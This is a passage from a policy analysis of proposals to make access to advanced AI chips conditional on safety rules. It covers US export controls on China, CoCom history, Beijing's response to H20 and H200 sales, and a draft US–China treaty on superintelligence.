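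O'Keefe's largest concession is that Chips for Peace "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted" if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic commentary, goes further. It recommends admitting states that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded, because excluding them might produce a rival coalition. That would point to inviting China at the start, while the club still had something to offer.

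### From export controls to a treaty

The Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build on the limits that the United States put on chip sales to China in October 2022 and that several allies later joined. It would turn these limits into a rule that any state could satisfy. Only states that met the standards of a new International AI Agency could import large quantities of the best AI chips.

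The plan has four phases:

1. Set up a registry of state-of-the-art AI chips. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Make each holder responsible for its chips, with random audits of suppliers and data centres. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder answers for it.
3. Require security features in the chips themselves, such as location checks, limits on linking chips into large clusters, and licences that the issuer can withhold.
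4. Refuse the chips to any state outside the agency.

The plan is appealing partly because its first three phases would help catch smugglers even if governments never took the last step. A government can begin without committing itself to a treaty. Nothing technical prevents members from going straight to the fourth phase, since the United States began denying chips to China without any of this equipment, but they would then be certifying states largely on trust.

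Belfield wants the agreement to cover only state-of-the-art AI chips. These make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected. Producer states would have a selfish reason to take part, because a country with lax rules could otherwise become a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, and undercut their regulated companies.

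Belfield expects the agency to begin without China. General hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the existing controls, and American fears of espionage could keep China out. Belfield admits that China could see the agreement as a further hostile act, that smugglers would have more to gain, and that states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access. Belfield answers the charge of hostility by arguing that the existing controls offer China no way out, whereas the agreement "at least provides a path for loosening this restriction".

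The rest of the plan makes that path look narrower. Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied project to build the most advanced AI, which China could not join. The project would get the newest chips first, passing older ones on later, and might eventually be the only buyer of new chips. Belfield writes that the project, like the chips agreement, would "continue and deepen" a situation in which China cannot compete at the frontier. Even if China were certified, it might then be free to import chips only after the allies had moved on to better ones. The chips agreement could be set up without the project, and on its own it would be a considerably better deal for China.

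### Building a lead before offering terms

Amodei's version, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would gain military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries that supported it (the "carrot"). Eventually, its isolated rivals would be better off accepting the same bargain and would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes this passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

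Amodei's bargain resembles a chip club because outsiders could eventually join. But a government could license its AI developers, as a club would require, and still compete with the United States, whereas Amodei's bargain would require it to stop competing. China would probably object to that far more than to any inspection, so the coalition would need an enormous advantage to make the offer attractive, which its military superiority is supposed to provide.

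Amodei updated the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He calls chips and chip-making tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and opposes selling them, or data centres, to China. He argues that denying them for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, under common rules for their own companies. He says much more about the denial than about any later offer to China. His proposal is closer to a plain export control than to conditional access, though he does want an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance.

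Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it would benefit commercially from the policy that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends. That does not make his argument wrong, and he lists AI companies among the dangers. Tegmark has a more basic objection, because he expects the attempt to build a lead to start a race in which both sides lose control of their AI. He would have the United States and China each adopt safety standards at home before pressing other countries to follow.

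The four plans would ask different things of an outsider and offer it different things in return.

| Plan | What a state must do | What it would get | China's expected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Enforce civilian AI standards and the trade limits on outsiders | Access to members' markets for AI goods, and eligibility for chips | A possible member, perhaps outside at first |
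| O'Keefe | Regulate advanced AI and help deny it to non-members | Chips, with aid for poorer states | Undecided |
| Belfield | Meet the agency's standards | Permission to import the best AI chips | Probably outside at first |
| Amodei's entente | Stop competing with the democracies | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | The main rival, which accepts terms later |

### The premises and what has happened to them

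The plans share four premises: the allies control the chokepoints in chip production, chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile for long, conditional access is milder than a flat ban, and the option to join gives outsiders a reason to comply. The first two are empirical claims about the industry. The third is mostly a matter of logic, though it depends on what the club bans. The fourth is a prediction about governments.

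The chokepoints were real when these plans appeared. O'Keefe says the United States and its democratic partners contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. Belfield notes that each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said the United States shares its advantage with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese scientists have since built a prototype EUV machine, according to a Reuters investigation that Brussels Report summarised, but it is still some way from producing chips in quantity.

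A chokepoint also helps only if those who hold it are willing to use it, and predictions about that have held up less well. Belfield expected the American controls to last for the foreseeable future because they had broad support in both parties. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, persuaded President Trump to drop a ban on selling the company's H20 chip to China, as Phenomenal World (2025) recounts. Chhabra (2025), by then at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the subject he most wanted it to remember. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected his company's proposals for chip controls and AI regulation.

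The premise about stockpiles has held up best. Belfield writes that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile" because companies must keep buying new generations to stay competitive. World AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so a state that doubled its stock of chips just before the club closed would delay its relative decline by only about seven months. But the premise doesn't cover new chips that the state makes itself.

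A ban with an exit is no harsher for the excluded state than the same ban without one. This supports Belfield's agreement, if the exit is genuine and the list of denied chips stays the same. It supports the other two proposals less clearly, because Trager and colleagues would add a ban on imports and O'Keefe would extend the restrictions to cloud computing and model weights. China could be worse off outside either club than it was under the 2022 controls. The comparison also changed when the United States allowed H20 sales. The H20 was not one of Nvidia's best chips, so a narrow club might have allowed it anyway, but a broad club would now take away access that China had regained.

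The case depends most on its premise about the open door, which is also the premise with the least evidence. It holds only if China values the chips more than it dislikes the conditions, and believes that members would sell to it once it complied. MeriTalk reported that the American government's AI plan of July 2025 promised exports of complete AI systems to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, American officials drafted a letter warning dozens of countries that joining China's rival framework would exclude them from the American coalition. Under that rule, a country could meet every safety requirement and still be excluded for joining China's framework.

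Trager and colleagues also assumed that the leading AI states would regulate AI at home, but JOLT Digest notes that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law and had withdrawn Biden's executive order on AI. California and New York have since passed laws for large developers, though a club would need to decide whether to certify a country based on state laws. There has been less progress on the benefit-sharing that O'Keefe's proposal assumes. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) finds that the American plan treats other countries as a market and offers allies little in return for their support. Allies have made more progress cooperating on supply through Pax Silica, a coalition that began with eleven signatory states, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

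The authors disagree most about how long this would take. Trager and colleagues propose that governments settle the structure of their organization within six months of a summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944. Belfield thinks the institutions may take years or decades, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. In 2024 Belfield also judged that China was years, if not decades, from supplying its own advanced chips. Amodei more recently estimated that China is several years behind in making them in quantity.

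If Belfield is right about the institutions and Amodei is right about the chips, China could be supplying its own chips before the club is ready to certify anyone. O'Keefe would have the club admit China at that point. But by then China would need the club's chips much less, so the founders would have to offer it something else to join.

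## The case that a club without China is an export-control bloc

Critics of starting without China doubt that the invitation to join later would be genuine. They expect the founders to be the governments that already deny chips to China, and they see the safety rules as a new justification for that policy.

### Who makes the objection

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese officials have since made much the same argument against successive American chip rules. In June 2026 He Yongqian, a commerce ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to "stop discriminatory measures against China", according to 闫's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). That November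 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to companies in five more countries, to stop chips reaching China through them. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". ("Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for one country applying its law to companies in another.) The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

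China is not a neutral critic of export controls, since it restricted its own rare earth exports in 2025. Its officials were also objecting to rules aimed at China, so their statements do not show how they would respond to a rule that applied to everyone.

In *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University in Shanghai see a wider ambition in a draft American rule that leaked in March 2026 and that the government withdrew about a week later. The rule would have covered buyers worldwide. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process. Larger buyers would have needed prior approval and might have had to disclose their business model and customers. For purchases above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to make a "matching investment"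 in American AI.

Yao and Li conclude that the United States is becoming a "gatekeeper of global AI infrastructure", and fear the world will split into an American camp and another that has to develop alone. A withdrawn draft is weak evidence of American policy, especially since a White House official said it did not reflect the president's views. But the demand for investment supports their suspicion, because a safety rule would not need to include it.

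Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, is more concerned about the countries caught between the two powers. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), he argues that American chip rules have created a legal hierarchy of states. The United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan because the factories use American software and equipment, and foreign companies obey because losing the American market could ruin them. A country ranked low has no international forum in which to contest its ranking and no right to an explanation.

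Kumar would require any such system to have at least a public and principled basis for classifying states, a role for the affected states in setting the criteria, and a review procedure. Kumar concedes that a system meeting these standards would still rank states and that powerful states would still have the most influence over it. Admitting China to a chip club might therefore satisfy Beijing but do little for the countries Kumar has in mind.

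### CoCom

O'Keefe's admission that a chip club might at first resemble CoCom matters because O'Keefe supports the club and CoCom was plainly an export-control bloc. The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as an informal body for coordinating controls on exports "to the Communist world". CoCom targeted a set of countries and offered them no rule of conduct they could follow to escape the controls.

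CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). CoCom never became a treaty, because some governments preferred not to advertise that they were discriminating against the Soviet bloc. Approvals had to be unanimous, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

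The controls had a military purpose. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons, so it relied on what the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) calls "maintaining technological superiority over potential adversaries". A communist government would have had to stop being an adversary to escape the controls, and handling its computers more responsibly would not have been enough.

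After the Korean War began, CoCom's members restricted trade with China even more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. They later relaxed those controls as their own commercial and geopolitical interests changed, although China had not passed any test of its conduct. Chinese officials therefore have some historical reason to think that access depends more on relations with Washington than on conduct.

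CoCom's list also tended to grow. Its members wanted to control only goods with military uses, but a country's army draws on its whole economy. During the Korean War and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials pushed for broader controls to weaken the Soviet "war economy". In the 1970s they shifted their focus from finished machines to the knowledge needed to make them. The Bucy Report of 1976, which guided this shift, argued for controls even on computers in commercial use, because such computers improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. When the aim is to weaken a rival, there is a case for controlling almost any useful technology.

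This does not mean CoCom failed. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. A government that mainly wants a lead over China might reasonably prefer a bloc to a club, but it could not then expect the offer of chips to change China's behaviour.

O'Keefe expects the chip club to develop further by adopting procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Those procedures would protect the Netherlands or South Korea from US pressure, but they would not help China, because the members alone would set the conditions under which outsiders could obtain high-risk AI models.

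### Five tests for telling enforcement from a bloc

Five tests can help distinguish a club that enforces a rule from a bloc that denies technology to a rival. The tests have no legal standing, and a real arrangement could pass some and fail others.

1. The members state the rule in advance.
2. The rule binds the members too.
3. The target can meet it.
4. Someone other than the target's rival judges compliance.
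5. Denial ends when the target complies.

Advance notice matters because a state cannot comply with a rule it has not seen, and because members could otherwise write the rule to exclude the rival. But AI changes quickly, so a threshold that catches only dangerous systems this year may miss some dangerous ones next year, and the club would have to revise it. This would probably be fair enough if the club published its method for making revisions and gave notice before each one took effect.

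A rule that binds the countries that wrote it is better evidence that they care about the conduct it forbids than a rule that exempts them. But a rule that applies to every country can still favor some of them. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, so a universal freeze on new chips would lock in its lead. Openly unequal rules can also win wide acceptance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest accept inspections, and nearly every state has joined it.

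A condition the target cannot meet amounts to a ban, but people will disagree about which conditions a state can meet. China could license its AI developers, but it could hardly stop being a rival of the United States, which is roughly what Amodei's entente would require. A demand that Chinese AI companies stop working with the army falls in between. China could agree to it in principle, but the United States would not accept the same demand for its own companies.

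The United States would gain, commercially and militarily, from a finding that China had broken the rules, so other governments would have reason to doubt an American verdict, even a correct one. Neutral judges would be hard to find, because most of the relevant experts are in the two rival countries and their close partners, and some of the evidence would come from spies. Letting the accused state block a decision, as the Kimberley Process did, would also be a mistake. A panel without American or Chinese members would avoid both problems, if the United States would accept its findings.

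The most important of the five tests is that denial ends when the target complies, because this gives the target something to gain. Members would still want a trial period, since a state could follow the rules until the chips arrived and then stop. The trial period would meet this test if it had a fixed end, but not if members could prolong it indefinitely. China might still have a reason to comply if the rules were unequal or the judge biased, but it would have no reason if members would never sell to it.

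### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind such measures. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". China can comply with that aim only by falling further behind.

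The treatment of chip factories shows how much the controls depended on who the buyer was. American officials would apply a presumption of refusal to equipment licences for an advanced factory in China if a Chinese company owned it, but would decide case by case if a foreign multinational did, even if the two factories made the same chips with the same machines. A defender could rightly reply that the owner's nationality affects who ends up with the chips, but a Chinese owner still had no way to qualify for case-by-case review.

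The limits also changed, and nobody in China could have worked out from the rule published in 2022 which chips would still be legal a year later. That rule covered a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had slower links, and sold it to China legally. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed threshold, which put the A800 off limits. American officials could say they were closing a loophole, much as a tax authority does, and the A800 was still very useful for training AI.

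China brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization should not review national security measures. Kumar notes that an earlier trade panel had rejected the idea that such measures are entirely beyond review, although it left governments wide discretion. No panel has yet ruled on AI chip controls, so the United States still decides for itself whether its rules are justified.

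### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, looked more like a club. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. The United States and 18 close allies would face almost no restrictions. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would remain shut out. Every other country could import computing power equivalent to up to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, and could double that limit by signing an agreement with the United States.

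The rule gave the middle group a form of conditional access. It specified what governments had to do to get more chips, and it let companies exceed the country caps if they met strict security and reporting standards. It also put obligations on American cloud companies, which would have had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

But the top group had no entry requirements. Israel, Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group, and the rule did not mention any way for a country to move up. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, who liked the basic structure, recommended adding one. The rule split the European Union, with 10 members in the top group and 17 in the middle one, according to Hmaidi and Chang's *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*. A cloud company serving customers in Austria might have put its data centre in Germany to avoid the permits.

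Hmaidi and Chang, who work at the German research institute MERICS, wrote that the Diffusion Rule "smacks of Cold War thinking". In their account, a middle-group country could get a higher cap by adopting equivalent export controls and preventing chips from reaching China. Most clubs, including the Kimberley Process, require members to help enforce the rules. But any state shut out of the Kimberley Process may join by meeting its requirements, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have rewarded countries with chips for helping to exclude particular states that had no way to join.

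The rule never took full effect. In February 2025 Hmaidi and Chang expected President Trump to keep it, because it suited his "America first" approach. His administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply. Any country that had begun negotiating for a higher cap had wasted its effort. This would give other countries reason to doubt a US promise of chips in return for safety rules that took years to put in place.

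### The January 2026 rule

The Trump administration also wrote the rule that came closest to offering China conditional access. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though not the newest, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, set out the licensing terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would no longer presume that they should refuse sales of these chips to buyers in China, but would decide case by case if the exporter could certify that the sale met a list of conditions.

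Some conditions concern the buyer, which must not be a military or intelligence user or use the chips for weapons. It must screen its customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not give the weights of models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless the bureau agrees.

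Other conditions protect American customers. The exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American buyers. For each chip model, the total computing power sold to China must also stay below half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell China at most 500,000 in total. Once American customers stopped buying the H200 and moved on to newer models, that ceiling would stop rising, and China could run out of permitted chips even if it followed every rule about its own conduct.

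A club would need outside verification, and the rules provide only a limited form of it. An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment, but it must have its headquarters in the United States, and it checks only that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The bureau decides everything else. It can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and it can refuse a licence even if the sale meets every condition.

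The bureau openly states its purpose in the rule's introduction, where it recognises a need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", nearly the same phrase the National Academies used for CoCom's purpose. The conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". None of them requires the buyer to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, or China to regulate its AI developers.

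The table applies the five tests to all three rules.

| Test | October 2022 controls | Diffusion Rule | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in advance | Took effect almost at once, and the limits later moved | Yes, four months ahead | Yes, but officials may still refuse |
| Binds members too | No | Partly, through duties on American cloud companies | No |
| Target can meet it | No | The middle group could, China could not | Partly, as the supply conditions are outside China's control |
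| Independent judge | No | No | Only for the chips' technical specifications |
| Denial ends on compliance | No | Higher caps for the middle group, nothing for China | No guarantee |

The United States did not present any of these rules as enforcing an AI safety agreement, so it would be unfair to call them failed attempts at one. They matter because the club's supporters want to build on them. O'Keefe describes the trade restrictions in Chips for Peace as a possible "broadening and deepening" of existing American efforts, and Belfield starts from the 2022 controls. The critics' case is strong as a description of the existing rules but weaker as a prediction, because a club could change each of the terms in the table.

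### How Beijing answered the H20 and H200 offers

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the 2023 export limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work.

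Location checks are among the most practical tools for a chip club, but they are also a kind of tracking. If Beijing regards them as a security threat, certification could be a heavy burden for China even if inspectors check only where the chips are. Open designs that Chinese engineers could examine, or servers run by a third country, might reduce that burden.

The H200 was a much better offer, and Beijing rationed it. In December 2025, days after Trump announced the sales, his AI adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a headline quoted in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies by May 2026. In July, it adds, Chinese officials told several firms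 that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models but should favour Chinese processors for running them, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived in August, under import licences that Chinese officials also granted case by case. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 chips. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in early November for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

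Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allowed.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips from the H200's product family to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import limits and political pressure in the United States are both possible causes. CBS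 News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia's sales to China were under scrutiny in the United States after revelations about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The halt is not yet proof that either government ended the trade.

### What a refused offer proves

The January H200 offer did not ask China to regulate AI, so we cannot infer from Beijing's response whether it would adopt safety rules in return for chips. The response does show that Beijing sees depending on American chips as a drawback, and a chip club would have the same drawback.

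The cost can be added to the earlier condition for joining. If d is the yearly cost to China of depending on foreign chips, China should accept an offer when

p(1 − s)V > c + d.

As before, V is the value of the trade, s is the share China can get without it, c is the cost of complying and p is the chance that compliance brings access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trade China cannot replace, (1 − s)V, is worth $20 billion a year. If Beijing puts the chance of dependable access under the January rule (p) at 50% and the cost of complying (c) at $2 billion, it should refuse when d is above $8 billion.

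Suppose a chip club offers the same chips under a treaty that raises the chance of access to 90%, but its inspections cost China $5 billion. The expected value of access is now $18 billion, or $13 billion after inspections, so China should accept if d is below $13 billion. If d is $10 billion, China would refuse the January offer but join the club, even though the club's conditions are stricter. Dependable supply would probably also lower d, since dependence is worse when the supplier may stop selling.

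Beijing had good reason to think the January offer was unreliable. The first chips arrived in August, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual AI chip licences. Even a company that met all the bureau's conditions could not have planned a data centre around that supply.

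On the other hand, Beijing may have wanted to limit imports whatever the terms. It steered companies towards Chinese processors for running AI models, which guaranteed its own chipmakers a large market. If building up that industry is its main goal, d is very large and no realistic club could offer enough to outweigh it. But Beijing allowed some imports, which suggests that d was not yet that large in 2026, at least for training, where Chinese chips could not yet match the H200.

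### How a bloc could become a club

Supporters of starting without China can accept much of this criticism and reply that institutions change. CoCom disbanded in 1994, and two years later many of its members helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 participating countries include Russia and other former members of the Soviet bloc, and it has no named target. Kumar cites the change as an example of a better arrangement replacing a worse one, because more states took part and the control lists were public.

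The precedent has two weaknesses. The Soviet Union had collapsed before CoCom's members let Russia in, so they were not admitting an active rival. They also gave up most of the enforcement when they replaced CoCom with Wassenaar, which Lind and Mastanduno describe as mainly a forum for exchanging information, in which each government decides for itself whether to approve an export. As relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the control lists and used the shared information to gather intelligence. China has never joined Wassenaar. A chip club that followed this path would admit more countries but lose most of its power to keep any out.

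To become a rule-based club and keep that power, a bloc would have to base its conditions on how AI is trained and used, and its own members would have to meet them first. That would be awkward for the United States, which still lacks a comprehensive federal AI law. The members would also have to drop conditions that depend on American sales or a buyer's nationality. An independent panel would judge compliance, and governments would have to issue licences within a fixed time unless the panel found a violation.

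American military policy is a harder obstacle than any of these. A civilian certificate would not ease American fears about the Chinese army, so the United States would probably keep separate controls, while China would probably refuse inspections of its military AI.

The club could avoid part of this problem by dividing chips into two classes. The newest chips would stay under military export controls, while certified states could buy those at or below a published level. The January rule suggests where that level might be, since the United States was willing to sell China the H200 without any safety conditions. The United States could offer the H200 again with AI safety conditions, a deadline for licensing decisions and no ceiling tied to American sales. It would be accepting more risk than in January by removing the ceiling, but China's response would be much better evidence about conditional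 access than its response to the January offer.

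## The case for keeping China inside, as treaty partner or as customer

If the United States offered China the H200 on safety conditions, it would still write the conditions. Two groups of writers want China inside from the start, for different reasons. One fears that somebody will build AI that humans cannot control, and would make China a co-founder of an agreement to prevent it. The other wants the United States to stay ahead, and would keep selling China chips so that China does not learn to do without them.

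### A draft agreement with China as co-founder

The most detailed plan of the first kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It contains a draft treaty against building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to make such AI safe, and they would hold it back for decades if necessary, which is far more than most supporters of a chip club want. But the treaty's chip rules amount to a chip club, because members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while other states could not buy them.

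An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips, check what they were doing and adjust the limits, and either founder could veto its decisions.

The draft limits AI training by the total number of calculations in a training run.

| Calculations in the run | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
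| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance notice with the code and data, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would cover models that are already old. Trager and colleagues set their licensing threshold at about the same level, but a developer above it would only need permission. The argument for making China a founder does not depend on the ban, and a club with milder rules could have the same two founders.

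Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities they had declared to the technical body. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to declare anything. At half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. They would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily do banned training.

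That holds only if algorithms stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what 432 do today. For this reason, the draft would restrict AI research as well as chips.

The draft's article on chip production is the most like the Kimberley Process. It would set up the chain of custody that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, from the factory to a monitored data centre. By default, officials would approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a version of the treaty, calls the right to make and own chips "a positive incentive to join".

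The rules for chip-making machines are stricter. Even a sale between members would need the consent of both founders, who would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can produce chips for much longer. A state might therefore join, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. The Council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to stop members from stockpiling.

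### Whom the club would then exclude

If China joined, most states outside the club would be unable to make AI chips, much as the states outside the Kimberley Process produce almost no diamonds. China's membership would also make other countries more dependent on the club, because a state the club turned away could no longer buy from Huawei.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI chips are worth $2 billion a year to a middle-sized country and that complying with the club's rules would cost it $500 million. If Chinese chips could replace 80% of that value, membership would be worth only $400 million, and the country would stay out. If China joined the club and smuggling could replace only 10%, membership would be worth $1.8 billion, and the country would join.

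The two founders would still need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to close the market. Scher and colleagues expect the founders' combined influence to bring in nearly every state, though they acknowledge that strong states will join only if it suits their interests. They point to a nuclear precedent for Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

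Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they suggest why China matters much more than any other outsider, and why the two countries could not ignore everyone else.

Cloud computing would be less of a problem for the club than for an export control. A company in a non-member state could still rent chips in a member state, but inspectors there would check how the chips were used. That is enough if the aim is to prevent dangerous training, but not if it is to deny a particular country computing power.

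The draft also does better than the American chip rules on most of the tests that distinguish a club from a bloc. Its limits bind the founders, any state can join, and a state that joins can expect to get chips. It fails the test of having an independent judge, because the United States and China would judge everyone, including themselves, and smaller countries would have two gatekeepers instead of one.

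### How the nuclear powers cooperated

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way during the Cold War. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. Neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and Moscow was particularly worried about West Germany. The Soviet Union also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The treaty now has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single such failure with superintelligence could be catastrophic.

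China's part in this history is a reason to make it a founder. It denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and stayed out until 1992. Many Western officials believe it helped Pakistan's weapons programme before then. A major supplier outside the rules was more dangerous than an ordinary outsider because it could help other countries build weapons.

The comparison is weaker on what the founders would give up, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the great powers keep their weapons, whereas the draft would stop American and Chinese companies from training their best models. Arms-reduction treaties are a closer match, and they show that rivals can agree to limits below what they already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more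 than 4,000 warheads. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and its inspectors counted missiles, which is much easier than checking what a chip is computing.

### Mistrust and spying

The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Under the draft, each would therefore run its own verification with its own intelligence services, so neither would need to trust the technical body. That body would have to pass on everything it learned. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

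Any member could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Both founders would have to approve each inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both founders objected.

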